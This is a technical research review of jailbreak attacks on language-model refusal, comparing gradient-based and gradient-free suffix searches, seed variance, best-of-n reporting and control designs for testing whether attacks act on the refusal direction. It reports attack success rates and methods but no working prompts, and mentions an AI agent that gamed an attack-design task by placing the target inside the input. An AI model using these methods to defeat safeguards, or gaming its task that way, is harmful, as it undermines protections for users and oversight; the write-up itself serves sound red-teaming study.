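Repeating the selection over many rounds makes the fall larger for both directions. The standard deviations for the two directions may differ, since suffixes could affect the refusal direction more than an average one. Such a difference would be informative, but an experimenter has to measure it.

A score based on the model's output can improve for more reasons. Suppose a random change improves the score by m through the refusal direction and by o through all other routes. Assume that m and o are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations σ_m and σ_o. The search selects for the sum m + o, and the expected share of the improvement that comes through the refusal direction is

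σ_m² / (σ_m² + σ_o²)

If the other routes vary three times as much as the refusal direction (σ_m = 1, σ_o = 3), this share is 1/(1 + 9) = 10%. The best of 1,000 changes then improves the score by about 10.2, but only about 1.0 of that comes from the refusal direction. The search can therefore improve the score substantially with little effect on the refusal direction.

Gradient-based attacks have the same problem. For a small step on free embeddings, let ∇m and ∇o be the gradients of the contributions through the refusal direction and through other routes, and assume they are at right angles. A step along the total gradient improves the score in proportion to |∇m|² through the refusal direction and |∇o|² through the other routes. If random changes are small and equally likely in all directions, σ_m and σ_o are proportional to |∇m| and |∇o|. The refusal direction's share of the improvement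 is then the same for both methods, so this simple model gives no reason to expect gradient-free attacks to be less specific than gradient-based ones.

Token swaps are large changes, so a random search may find effects that the gradient doesn't predict. This may have happened with one of He and colleagues' hardened film-review classifiers, on which RandomToken succeeded 38% of the time and GCG 26%. The researchers suspect that random suffixes exploited a bias towards calling negative reviews positive, which GCG had not fully exposed. This is one case out of 12, and GCG might also have found the bias with another seed.

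The affirmative opening that most attacks on refusal aim for can become more likely for many reasons. The RAILS paper sorts its successful strings into six strategies, including role-play and imitation of computer code. The most common were unusual formatting and attempts to override instructions. These labels describe the text, so they don't show whether the strategies lower the refusal projection by different amounts, but they suggest that the strings may work in several ways.

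A search scored by a list of refusal phrases can produce gibberish. Requiring a specific affirmative sentence partly prevents this.

*Claudini* reports an extreme example of an unintended solution. The researchers asked AI agents to design better attack algorithms for forcing a model to output random tokens. Because the input was longer than the target, GPT-5.5 designed an algorithm that started with the target already inside the input. Its average test loss was 0.04, far below that of any ordinary method. The researchers excluded this result because it didn't measure how well the algorithm could search.

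### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have run both continuous and gradient-free attacks against the same refusal direction, with several seeds and control directions. Among the closest studies, Akar compared free vectors and tokens on the same activation target, but only for German answers and always with gradients. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* aimed token searches at the refusal direction, also with gradients. Hofer and colleagues used no gradients but measured only the agent's actions.

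The experiment would use one model, one refusal direction and the same harmful requests throughout. Four methods would try to bring the projection at a given layer and position to the same value:

- gradient descent on free vectors
- an evolution strategy on free vectors
- GCG
- GCG with random proposals

All four would have the same suffix length and compute budget, with a backward pass counted as two forward passes.

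The evolution strategy is the least familiar part, but it is feasible. *Projection-Free Evolution Strategies for Continuous Prompt Search* (2026) tuned free prompt vectors for ordinary language tasks with 5,000 evaluations per run and five seeds. Its prompt for RoBERTa-Large was the same size as the one Sun and colleagues tuned. Searching only a random subspace, as Sun and colleagues did, limited the quality of the result, and a larger budget didn't make up for this. The experiment could therefore search all the numbers in the prompt vectors directly.

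Suppose the four methods lowered the refusal projection by these invented amounts:

| | With gradients | Without gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Free vectors | 10 | 7 |
| Real tokens | 5 | 4 |

Restricting the search to tokens would then mean a loss of 5 units with gradients and 3 without. Removing gradients would mean a loss of 3 units for free vectors and 1 for tokens. Comparing opposite corners of the table would show only the total difference of 6 units.

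Each method would need several runs per request that differed only in the search seed. The refusal direction can stay fixed across these runs, and the seed used to compute it doesn't seem to matter much. *AnchorRep* (2026) computed a refusal direction for Llama 3 8B with five seeds and found an average cosine similarity of 0.995 between the results.

The same four methods would also target control directions. This comparison works only if refusal is robust to unrelated changes, which it may not be in small models. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), removing up to ten random directions left refusal rates unchanged in Qwen3 8B and 14B, but removing random directions in Qwen3 1.7B raised the success rate of harmful requests from 22% to 45%. A model with at least 8 billion parameters would therefore be a better choice.

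A large enough change to the activations can disrupt refusal even in a random direction. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) pushed activations along three random directions. A moderate push left at least 29 of 30 refusals intact, but a push four times as strong along one of the directions turned 16 of the 30 into wrong answers. The experimenters would therefore also need to record how far each attack moved the activations overall.

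If gradient-free attacks are less specific, the choice of target should matter less for random token search than for gradient descent on free vectors, which should end refusal much more often when it targets the refusal direction than when it targets a control direction. Testing GCG, which uses gradients but has to use real tokens, would show whether any loss of specificity comes from the missing gradients or already appears with the restriction to real tokens.

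## Why do different random seeds give different attacks?

A token search makes thousands of random choices, and each swap it accepts changes which later swaps will help. Two runs that differ only in their seed therefore soon diverge and nearly always end with different suffixes. The runs may still have similar success rates, but they can succeed on different requests or break refusal in different ways inside the model. Gradient-based token searches also vary between seeds, so this variation alone is not evidence against gradient-free searches.

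### Where the randomness comes from

Six things can change the measured result of an attack:

- the starting suffix, if the search begins from random tokens
- the proposed swaps, which GCG draws at random from its shortlist in every round
- the training requests, if the attacker optimises one suffix for many requests
- the model's answers, if the software samples each token instead of always taking the most probable one
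- numerical precision, because rounding can reverse the order of two nearly equal scores
- the judge, which may label the same reply differently on different occasions

The seed of a search normally fixes only the starting suffix and the proposed swaps, so results can vary even with the same seed. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured some of this variation on Vicuna 7B. They re-ran 700 finished prompts with software that always took the most probable token, and 6.3% of the replies still differed from the originals. The replies that differed typically matched the originals for about 450 characters, until two tokens had almost equal scores and rounding determined which was chosen. The language model used as the judge gave different verdicts in 4.7% of pairs of identical calls.

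Such errors partly cancel out in a success rate. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that technical differences in running the models changed the success rates of finished attack strings by at most 1 to 3 points. The search for those strings can cause much larger differences.

### How an early swap can decide the result

Suppose a suffix has two positions, both filled with x at the start, and the search can put A or B in either. The losses are:

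| First token | Second token x | Second token A | Second token B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| **A** | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| **B** | 7 | 9 | 4 |

The best first swap puts in a B, which lowers the loss from 10 to 7, and the best second swap adds another B, which lowers it to 4. Any one swap from there raises the loss, so a search that accepts only improvements is stuck in a local optimum. If the first random batch happens to contain no B, the search puts in an A instead, for a loss of 8. It then reaches AA, with a loss of 2, so this seed gets a better final result despite a worse first round.

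Two runs of GCG rarely make even the same first swap. With the settings that Akar used, GCG shortlists 256 tokens for each of 20 positions, which gives 5,120 possible swaps, and tests 512 of them at random. Each swap has about a 10% chance of being tested. Two runs choose the same swap only if the best one across both batches is in both, which happens about 5% of the time. Gradient descent on free vectors doesn't randomly sample swaps, so two runs from the same starting vectors can differ only through rounding.

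Cardoso and colleagues used GCG to find text that activates learned directions in Gemma 2 2B. The starting text strongly affected whether the search succeeded, and prompts optimised in parallel often ended with drastically different losses. Their method, ADAPT, keeps several groups of candidates separate so that one candidate that does well early can't take over the search.

Gradient-free attacks on image classifiers also vary with the seed. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2026) ran a random search 1,000 times on each image, with a different seed each time. The resulting perturbations differed in quality as well as content, which the paper takes as evidence of many local optima. Differences in content alone would not show this, because a single flat region can contain many equally good solutions.

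### The effect of the starting text

LeVi, Himelstein and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Attack Initializations as Extractors of Compliance Directions*, started GCG and the embedding attack from several different suffixes. They tested 50 HarmBench requests on each of two models:

| Starting suffix | GCG, Llama 2 7B | GCG, Vicuna 7B | Embedding attack, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One character repeated | 50% | 98% | 100% |
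| Random tokens | 22% | 96% | 100% |
| An earlier attack, chosen at random | 78% | 96% | 100% |
| The best of 25 earlier attacks for the request | 100% | 98% | 100% |

On Llama 2, GCG's success rate ranged from 22% to 100%, while the embedding attack always succeeded. This supports the idea that free vectors depend less on their starting point, but the experiment exaggerates the difference because LeVi and colleagues deliberately let GCG test only 16 candidates per round instead of the usual 512. They also counted a GCG attack as successful if the reply contained no refusal phrase, but required the embedding attack to produce its exact target text.

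The pattern was less clear on AdvBench. GCG on Llama 2 succeeded on 90% of requests when it started from a repeated character and 76% when it started from random tokens. The embedding attack on Vicuna succeeded on 86% of requests from three of its five starting points and 100% from the other two, so the starting point can also matter for continuous attacks.

LeVi and colleagues compared 18 starting suffixes for each request and found that those with a lower loss before the search began usually needed fewer steps. The median rank correlation between initial loss and number of steps was 0.74 on Llama 2 and 0.46 on Vicuna.

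The starting text may hardly matter when the task is easy and the search is larger. Akar started ActGCG, which searches for suffixes that imitate a steering vector, from a plain request to answer in German instead of a row of x's. On four models, this changed the result by at most two of 30 prompts.

The choice of training requests can have a larger effect. LeVi and colleagues sorted 25 requests into five groups by similarity and optimised one suffix for each group. On separate validation requests, the five suffixes succeeded 0%, 4%, 8%, 60% and 64% of the time on Llama 2. Each suffix came from a single search, so these differences reflect both the training requests and randomness in the search.

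### ActGCG with five seeds

Akar ran the German task on Gemma 2 2B with five seeds at each of four steering strengths between 1.0 and 3.0. The success rate varied between seeds, but a strength of 2.0 was still the best overall. Akar also used five seeds for each of six suffix lengths, from 5 to 50 tokens. The results varied little at 20 tokens, the length used in the other experiments.

In a separate test, Akar changed the numerical precision. Akar normally stored the model's weights in a 16-bit format, which keeps two to three significant digits. At strength 1.0, ActGCG succeeded on 53.3% of prompts in this format and 70.0% in a 32-bit format, which keeps about seven. The difference is five prompts out of 30, which Akar notes is within the variation between seeds. Higher precision may help, but one run in each format isn't enough to show that.

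This uncertainty also affects the comparison with free vectors. On the same task and model, the soft suffix succeeded on 29 prompts and the discrete suffix on 16. If the discrete suffix had succeeded on 21, as it did in the higher-precision run, the gap would have shrunk from 13 prompts to 8, which is still substantial.

Akar ran the refusal experiments with only one seed. The spread across seeds on the German task may not predict the spread on refusal well, because success rates on refusal were lower and the search was still improving when it stopped.

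### The same success rate with different successes

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran a gradient-free attack on Vicuna 7B with three seeds. They used an evolutionary search to place sentences from a fixed pool of 30 before each of 100 harmful requests, aiming to make an affirmative opening more likely. At most 2% of the final prompts were the same in any two runs. The average success rate was 74%.

To see whether the runs succeeded on the same requests, they calculated the correlation φ between the runs' lists of successes and failures. A value of 1 means that two runs succeeded on exactly the same requests, and 0 means that they overlapped only as much as chance predicts. The three pairs of runs had values of 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, with an average of 0.62. If two runs both have success rate p, the share of requests on which they disagree is

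2p(1 − p)(1 − φ)

With p = 0.74 and φ = 0.62, this is about 15%. Two runs could therefore have the same success rate but different outcomes on about 15 of the 100 requests, compared with about 38 for unrelated runs.

The judge accounts for only a small part of the variation between seeds. When it graded the same replies twice, φ between the two gradings averaged 0.93, or about three disagreements per 100 replies. Most of the remaining variation probably came from the search, even though the search had almost fully maximized the probability of the affirmative opening (median log-probability −0.001). Different seeds reached nearly the same loss but got harmful answers to different sets of requests.

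*SALSA* (2026), which trains a generator to produce suffixes from random numbers, found much less variation in its success rate. Across five seeds on Llama 2 13B, the rate averaged 98.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. But a rate this close to 100% has little room to vary, and the seeds affected only the sampling of suffixes, not the training of the generator.

These results distinguish variation in the string from variation in how often it succeeds. The internal mechanism may vary independently of both. Two unrelated strings might lower the refusal projection by the same amount, while two strings that succeed equally often might work differently, one by lowering the projection and the other by confusing the model about the request. Showing that a search is non-specific therefore requires measuring activations from several runs.

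### Five ways to aim at the refusal direction

*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* calls its token search on the refusal projection Activation-Guided GCG. The search used the direction that Arditi and colleagues had computed for Llama 2 7B at layer 14 and the last position of the instruction. Let s be the projection of an activation onto this direction. The paper tested five losses:

- **Single:** s² at layer 14 and the last position
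- **Negative:** s at the same place, which rewards pushing the projection below zero
- **Layer:** the average of s² over all positions in layer 14
- **Token:** the average of s² over all layers at the last position
- **All:** the average of s² over all layers and positions

The paper optimised one suffix per loss on AdvBench requests and tested it on separate harmful requests:

| Method | No refusal phrase | Harmful by Llama Guard | Harmful by HarmBench |
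|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary GCG | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Single | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| Negative | 81% | 3% | 3% |
| Layer | 81% | 3% | 1% |
| Token | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Refusal direction removed | 98% | 54% | 62% |

All did best by phrase matching and Llama Guard, but Single did best by HarmBench's classifier. The HarmBench scores are so low that a few requests determine the order. With 100 test requests, for example, a rate of 4% would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

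The larger problem is that the table covers only one suffix per loss function, the one with the lowest training loss. The test requests were separate, so choosing the suffix this way doesn't inflate its score. But another seed might have produced a suffix that did much better or worse on all the requests at once, so the 7-point lead of All over Single by phrase matching could be due to the seed. Testing the same suffix several times, as the paper did for Soft-GCG, measures variation in the model's answers but not in the search.

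*Accelerating Adversarial Suffix Optimization via Continuous Relaxation and Activation-Guided Objectives*, an abstract of the same work for ICLR 2026, found that suppressing refusal at a single layer and position worked better than suppressing it everywhere, and inferred that refusal is localised. The July 2026 paper found instead that the global loss, which suppresses refusal everywhere, worked better, and inferred that refusal is distributed. One suffix per loss is too little evidence for either conclusion.

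### Do different runs converge inside the model?

LeVi and colleagues argue that gradient-based attacks on different requests gradually move the activations along a single "compliance direction". They define an attack's direction as the average activation with the attack minus the average without it, at the last position of the instruction:

Δ = mean(with attack) − mean(without attack)

They calculated Δ for each layer and averaged the results. For GCG on Llama 2, they compared Δ after 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 steps and found cosine similarities between 0.91 and 0.98. As the attack's loss fell, Δ turned further away from the refusal direction, with a correlation of 0.98 between the loss and Δ's similarity to that direction over six checkpoints. Ordinary GCG optimises only for an affirmative opening, so this is good evidence that it can affect the refusal direction without being optimised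 to do so.

The similarities are weaker evidence that different seeds converge, because they compare stages of the same optimisation, and a suffix may keep many of its tokens from one stage to the next. Any added text also shifts the activations, and without random suffixes for comparison, we can't tell how much of the similarity comes from this.

Averaging over many requests can also hide large differences between runs. Suppose every run shifts the activations by a shared vector of length 1 and a vector of length 3 that is specific to that run. If these specific vectors are at right angles to the shared one and to each other, the cosine similarity between two runs is

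1/(1 + 9) = 0.10

Averaging over 50 runs shrinks the squared length of the specific part to 9/50 = 0.18. Two such averages have a similarity of 1/(1 + 0.18) ≈ 0.85, even though the individual runs have little in common.

The results from different starting suffixes support convergence more directly. On Llama 2, starting GCG from a suffix optimised for another request raised its success rate from 50% to 78%, even though LeVi and colleagues chose that suffix at random from a set with a success rate of only 44%. Suffixes found for different requests must therefore share something useful, though it need not be an effect on the refusal direction. Calculating Δ for each run and comparing it across seeds would be a direct test. The same test on gradient-free attacks would show whether they vary more.

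### How many seeds does a comparison need?

On Gemma 2 2B, Akar's refusal suffixes drew harmful answers to 6 of 22 requests, or 27%. If the requests are a random sample, the standard error is

√(0.27 × 0.73/22) ≈ 0.095

or 9.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 48%. Doubling the length of the search raised the rate to 32%, which is one more request and far too small a change to interpret.

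Comparing two methods also requires allowing for the spread between seeds. Let σ be its standard deviation and D the true difference between the methods. To detect this difference with 80% power in a test at the 5% level, each method needs about

m = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/D²

seeds. If σ and D are both 10 points, m is about 16. With five seeds per method, the same test could reliably detect only differences of nearly 20 points. The value of σ is an assumption here, and an experimenter would have to estimate it from a few trial runs.

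More seeds can't make up for too few requests. Suppose the attack runs a separate search for each of n requests, with m seeds per request, and the correlation between runs is φ. The standard error of the average success rate is then roughly

√(p(1 − p)/n × (φ + (1 − φ)/m))

With Alotaibi and Ahmed's values of p = 0.74 and φ = 0.62, testing 22 requests with one seed gives a standard error of 9.4 points. Using 16 seeds reduces it only to 7.5, while using 100 requests and one seed reduces it to 4.4. Most of the uncertainty arises because some requests are much easier to attack than others. Testing both methods on the same requests removes much of this uncertainty from the comparison.

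An attack that uses one suffix for all requests needs to be run with several seeds, however many requests it is tested on. All the results depend on the same search, so testing the suffix on more requests doesn't average out a lucky or unlucky search.

In *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026), language models create attacks by repeatedly revising a prompt, and each seed ends with a different best attack. The paper's confidence intervals account for uncertainty from both the attack runs and the test items. To calculate them, the paper simulates 10,000 repetitions of the study, each time drawing new samples of both.

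*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which reproduces 30 published attacks, uses fixed seeds or deterministic settings wherever the software supports them. Fixing the seed or settings helps others repeat the same run, but it doesn't show whether that run was typical.

### Reporting the best of several runs

Suppose an attack has an average success rate of 27% and a standard deviation of 10 points between seeds. If the results are normally distributed, the best of five runs will average about 39%. A paper that reports only the best run overstates the typical result by about 12 points.

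Counting a request as broken if any of the five runs succeeds inflates the figure much more. If each run had an independent 27% chance on every request, the combined rate would be

1 − 0.73⁵ ≈ 79%

Runs tend to succeed on the same requests, so adding a second run raises the combined success rate less than it would if the runs were independent. If two independent runs each had a success rate of 74%, at least one would succeed on 93% of requests. With the correlation that Alotaibi and Ahmed measured, that figure would be about 81%.

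Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison that mixed the two ways of counting. On Llama 2 13B, a method called Generation Exploitation scored 89% and GCG scored 31%, but the first score was based on the best of 392 replies to each request and the second on a single reply.

They then sampled 50 replies to each of 160 unmodified requests from Llama 2 7B, at a setting that makes its answers highly random. The judge found at least one success for 83% of the requests. Repeated sampling can therefore produce many successes without an attack, although this result is weak evidence about the model's safety because many of the requests were fairly innocuous.

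Changing the number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception, which wraps a request in a fictional story, with repeated rewriting of the request. On Vicuna, rewriting led by 32 points when it was allowed up to 25 replies and DeepInception was allowed one. Rewriting trailed by 50 points when each was allowed up to five. The second test also reduced rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not fully explain the reversal.

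Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts 2% of failed replies as successes, and these errors are independent, it will count at least one of 50 failures as a success 64% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 replies from Llama 2 for each of 50 unmodified harmful requests. Phrase matching found at least one success for every request, while a stricter judge found one for half of them.

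Best-of-many results are especially unstable when success is rare. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) made 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests and counted the requests with at least one success. Repeating the experiment with another seed changed the count from 67 to 69 on one model, from 22 to 23 on another, and not at all on a third. On a Gemma model, where fewer than about 1% of attempts succeeded, the count fell from 15 to 8. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, so two such experiments will give different results for that request 46% of the time.

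## How can one test whether an attack acts on refusal specifically?

To test whether a successful attack works through the refusal direction, an experimenter needs controls, meaning comparable attacks or directions unrelated to refusal. The experimenter can also undo the attack's effect on the projection onto that direction and see whether the model refuses again. Most published tests of this kind concern steering vectors, but the designs mostly apply to suffixes too.

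### Three senses of specificity

An attack on refusal can be specific in three senses:

- **Directional:** it moves the activations further along the refusal direction than along matched control directions.
- **Causal:** undoing that movement restores refusal.
- **Behavioural:** it changes refusal but leaves the model's other abilities as they were.

An attack can pass one test of specificity and fail another. A gibberish suffix might lower the refusal projection more than any control does, but also ruin the model's arithmetic. Another suffix might end refusal and leave the arithmetic intact without changing the projection.

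Comparing movement along different directions requires a common scale, because activations naturally vary more along some directions than others. For a unit vector u, the standardised shift is

z(u) = mean(h_attack·u − h_plain·u) / s(u)

The mean is over the test requests, each run with and without the attack. The divisor s(u) is the standard deviation of h·u over ordinary harmless prompts at the same layer and position. Suppose an attack lowers the refusal projection by 6 and the projection on a control direction by 1. If the standard deviations are 2 and 0.25, the standardised shifts are −3 and −4, so the control projection moved further relative to its normal range. The divisor excludes harmful prompts because the gap between harmful and harmless prompts would inflate it mainly for the refusal direction.

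The rank of the refusal direction among B control directions gives a p-value. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, use the formula

p = (1 + k)/(B + 1)

where k is the number of controls that do at least as well as the direction under test. Beating all of 19 random directions gives p = 1/20 = 0.05, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99. Testing against several families of controls takes more. With three families and a correction for multiple tests, the lowest value that 100 directions per family could give was 3/101, or about 0.03, so Luo and colleagues used 320. The p-value is the chance that a direction no different from the controls would rank this high, so it is only as informative as the controls.

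### Random and placebo text

The first control for a suffix is a set of random suffixes of the same length. If they lower the refusal projection as much as the attack does, the attack has no directional specificity. The experimenter can also shuffle the attack's own tokens, which preserves any effect of unusual vocabulary. Neither control accounts for the search having tested thousands of candidates and kept the best.

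Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, used a text control of this kind. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues. The researchers asked the model whether it had intended each reply. Their "recognition gap" is the share of ordinary replies for which the model answered yes, minus the share of prefilled replies for which it did. The gap measures how well a model recognises an attack on itself, which is a different behaviour from refusal.

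The placebo was a set of harmless openings of the same length, unrelated to the request. On the Qwen3 models, the placebo produced a gap within 1 point of zero, while the real attack produced a gap of 22 points on the 8B model and 42 on the 14B model. These models evidently responded to the harmful content. On two Gemma 3 models, the placebo produced at least as large a gap as the attack, so their response didn't depend on harm. They may have been responding to the mismatch between the opening and the request.

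### When a random direction works as well

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim also removed the refusal direction from the weights of six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The recognition gap fell to nearly zero in all six, and it fell most on Qwen3 14B, by 73.9 points. By itself, this looks like strong evidence that this behaviour depends on the refusal direction.

They then removed ten random directions, one at a time. On Qwen3 14B, which had the most impressive result, removing a random direction narrowed the gap by about as much as removing the refusal direction, so the evidence of specificity was weakest there. On Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, removing the refusal direction narrowed the gap more than removing any of the ten random ones. Gemma 3 27B had the clearest separation, with an average gap of 17.6 points after removing a random direction, close to its original value, and 2.4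 after removing the refusal direction.

Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed within 2.1 points of the original in every case, including after random removal. An edit can therefore leave a model's knowledge intact and still change a behaviour through a direction with no known connection to that behaviour.

Random steering can also weaken refusal itself. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added random vectors to the activations of models that had refused a harmful request. They tried 1,000 vectors on each of 100 requests from JailbreakBench. On average, Llama 3 8B then complied 17% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 10%. The judge counted incoherent replies as safe, so they don't inflate these figures.

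The vectors were large, at 2 times the average activation length on Llama and 1.5 times on Qwen, but a random vector hardly changes the refusal projection directly. Llama 3 8B has activations of 4,096 numbers, so if the average activation has length 1, a random vector of length 2 typically changes the projection by only about 2/√4096 ≈ 0.03. It may still weaken refusal indirectly, because each layer normalises its input. Adding a vector of length 2 at right angles to an activation of length 1 gives a length of √5 ≈ 2.24. Normalisation then shrinks the original activation, including its refusal component, to 45% of its original size.

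How much random steering weakens refusal is uncertain. The first version of *The Rogue Scalpel* reports harmful compliance of 2–27% under random steering, depending on the model and prompt, while the abstract of a later version reports 1–13%. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations within a plane, and using a plane spanned by two random directions had little or no effect on refusal in five of six models. Rotation doesn't lengthen the activations, which may be why it did less damage. In *Genesis Steering* (2026), random directions scored 0.18 and 0.08 for steering refusal on two models, while refusal directions computed from small random samples of examples scored between 0.93 and 0.97.

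An experimenter therefore can't assume that a random direction is neutral, and needs to compare more than one with no intervention. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), the single random control lowered the measured behaviour by 6.6 points at one strength and 7.8 at another. Steering vectors for other behaviours are no safer as controls. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that vectors learned from harmless data, for purposes such as correct formatting, also weakened refusal.

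### Why equal-length random directions are a weak control

Most random directions have the opposite problem of doing too little. Researchers usually draw them isotropically, with every orientation equally likely, and scale them to the length of the vector under test. On Qwen3 14B, whose activations have 5,120 numbers, their cosines with the tested vector should have a standard deviation of 1/√5120 ≈ 0.014, which is what Luo and colleagues measured. Isotropic directions are thus almost at right angles to the tested vector and to nearly everything else the model is known to represent, so outperforming them is a weak test.

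Luo and colleagues show how low with a vector meant to stop Qwen3 14B from agreeing with users' false claims. It raised their behaviour score by 4.23, more than any of 320 isotropic directions did. But these directions still raised the score by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% of the vector's effect. The researchers then sorted 960 control directions of three kinds by their cosine with the vector:

| Average cosine with the tested vector | Share of its effect |
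|---|---|
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

A direction with a cosine of only 0.30 had nearly three quarters of the effect. A researcher who found that direction first would see that it easily outperformed the isotropic controls and might conclude that it was the model's representation of the behaviour. But the comparison can only show that a direction works better than nearly unrelated ones, not that it is the one the model uses.

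Comparison with random controls also can't show what the direction controls. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), steering vectors had an average standardised effect of 4.94 compared with five random controls of equal length, and the result barely depended on which control the researchers used. When they reversed the way the answers were encoded, the average effect was zero.

### Shuffled labels

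A stricter control repeats the procedure that produced the vector, but with random labels. Suppose a researcher takes the difference d_i between the two activations in each pair of examples, then averages these differences to get the vector. Shuffling the labels within each pair flips the sign of each d_i at random before averaging. The control vector comes from the same examples and the same kind of activations, so if the original vector works better, this rules out the possibility that any vector built from these activations would have worked equally well.

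Shuffling removes less than one might expect. Suppose each difference has a component of 3 along the average direction and a component of 4 in some direction of its own, for a total length of 5. After random sign flips, the 3s don't cancel exactly. Over n pairs, their average has a standard deviation of 3/√n, while the whole shuffled vector has a typical length of about 5/√n. Its cosine with the original vector therefore has a standard deviation of about 3/5 = 0.6, however many pairs there are. The general formula is

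A = rms(d_i·u) / rms(|d_i|)

where u is the average direction and rms is the root mean square over the pairs. For the vector above, Luo and colleagues calculated A = 0.61 and measured a standard deviation of 0.58. A quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the original.

Four of the 320 shuffled vectors had a larger effect than the tested vector, so the adjusted p-value was 0.016, above the preset threshold of 0.01. All four had cosines of at least 0.80 with the tested vector, so the failure is weak evidence that the vector isn't specific. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing A and each control's cosine with the tested vector, which requires no further runs of the model. Flipping exactly half of the signs would also help, because the 3s in the example would then cancel. Luo and colleagues used a balanced design like this in a later experiment.

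A refusal direction computed from shuffled harmful and harmless prompts probably has the same problem, because the difference between the two groups accounts for much of the variation in the activations.

Shuffling can also test a mapping between two models. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* fitted a rotation that maps one model's activations onto another's, using the same prompts in both. A harm detector trained on the first model then separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly in the second. After a rotation fitted on mismatched prompts, the detector ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one only 33% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, so the result depended on pairing the prompts correctly.

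### Controls matched for disruption

A random vector of the same length as the attack vector is a weak control, because two vectors of equal length can disrupt a model to very different degrees. If the random vector has little effect on the model's layers, it will also have little effect on refusal, and comparing it with the attack can't show whether the attack targets refusal or disrupts everything. A better control is a vector that disrupts the model on unrelated prompts as much as the attack does.

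A standard measure of disruption is the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities before (p) and after (q):

KL = Σ p·log(p/q)

Luo and colleagues scaled every vector until its average KL divergence on neutral prompts was between 0.09 and 0.11. For comparison, an intervention that shifts a model from an even split between two tokens to a 70 to 30 split produces a divergence of about 0.09. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the vector's length, so a random direction that causes a sixteenth of the divergence of another vector at equal length has to be four times as long to match it.

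Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, compared steering vectors with all three kinds of control in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, across seven behaviours including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy. Raj chose the layers and strengths on separate data, which left 109 settings to test, and drew 20 controls of each kind for each setting. The real vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points, compared with less than half a point for each kind of control.

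Some types of control were harder to beat than others, although these averages make them look equal. Raj counted the settings in which the real vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its 20 controls. It did so in 105 of 109 settings for random directions of equal length, 92 for random directions of equal disruption and 79 for shuffled labels. On Llama 3.1, it passed this threshold for shuffled labels in only 17 of 32 settings. Shuffled vectors can point partly towards the real one or partly away from it, so their effects cancel in the average even when many are large.

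An experimenter can't scale a random token suffix to make it as disruptive as a suffix attack. Instead, they could generate many random suffixes, measure how much each changes the model's output on harmless requests, and keep those whose effects are closest to the attack's.

### Changing the search's target

All the controls so far are directions or texts that no one has optimised, so they don't account for the effect of selection by the search. A fair comparison runs the same search with the same budget on a control direction, then measures how far each search moved its own target and how often the model still refused. If refusal falls as much when the search targets an unrelated direction, the search itself breaks refusal regardless of its target.

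The experimenter can also reverse the objective, so the search selects prompts that should increase refusal. *Refusal Before Decoding* (Collu, Conte and colleagues, 2026) modified the evolutionary search AutoDAN to score prompts by a probe's prediction instead of the probability of an affirmative opening. The probes were small classifiers trained to predict from the activations at one layer whether the model would refuse. At the best layers, they were more than 99% accurate.

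| Model and layer of the probe | Selecting for less refusal | Selecting for more refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, layer 1 | 96% | 96% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, layer 10 | 96% | 96% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, layer 14 | 92% | 99% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, layer 1 | 93% | 92% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, layer 17 | 87% | 89% |

The figures are attack success rates with the simplest type of probe. With a slightly more complex probe, reversing the objective also changed success by at most 7 percentage points. AutoDAN's handwritten starting template alone succeeded on 34% of requests on Llama and 4% on Qwen3Guard. The search therefore contributed a great deal, but apparently not by following the probe. Collu and colleagues attribute most of the success on these models to replacing words with synonyms and to the evolutionary search in general.

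The search procedure may make the probe look less useful than it is. In each round, the target model answered the top-ranked prompts, and the search stopped as soon as a judge found a harmful answer. The attack therefore had up to 80 rounds of attempts in either direction. A stricter test would allow only one final prompt per run and also compare the refusal projection at the end.

On a larger model, Qwen 3.6 27B, the score clearly mattered. The template never succeeded, probes at layer 1 led to success on 28% to 32% of requests, and probes at layer 10 on 79% to 82%. Collu and colleagues didn't reverse the objective on this model, where the reversal would have been most informative.

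### Restoring the projection

To test for causal specificity, the experimenter leaves the attack in place and resets only the refusal projection. If c is the projection that the same request has without the attack, the edit is

h′ = h + (c − h·r̂)r̂

Applying it at every layer stops later layers from lowering the projection again. The share of the attack's effect that this undoes is

(refusal after restoration − refusal under attack) / (refusal without attack − refusal under attack)

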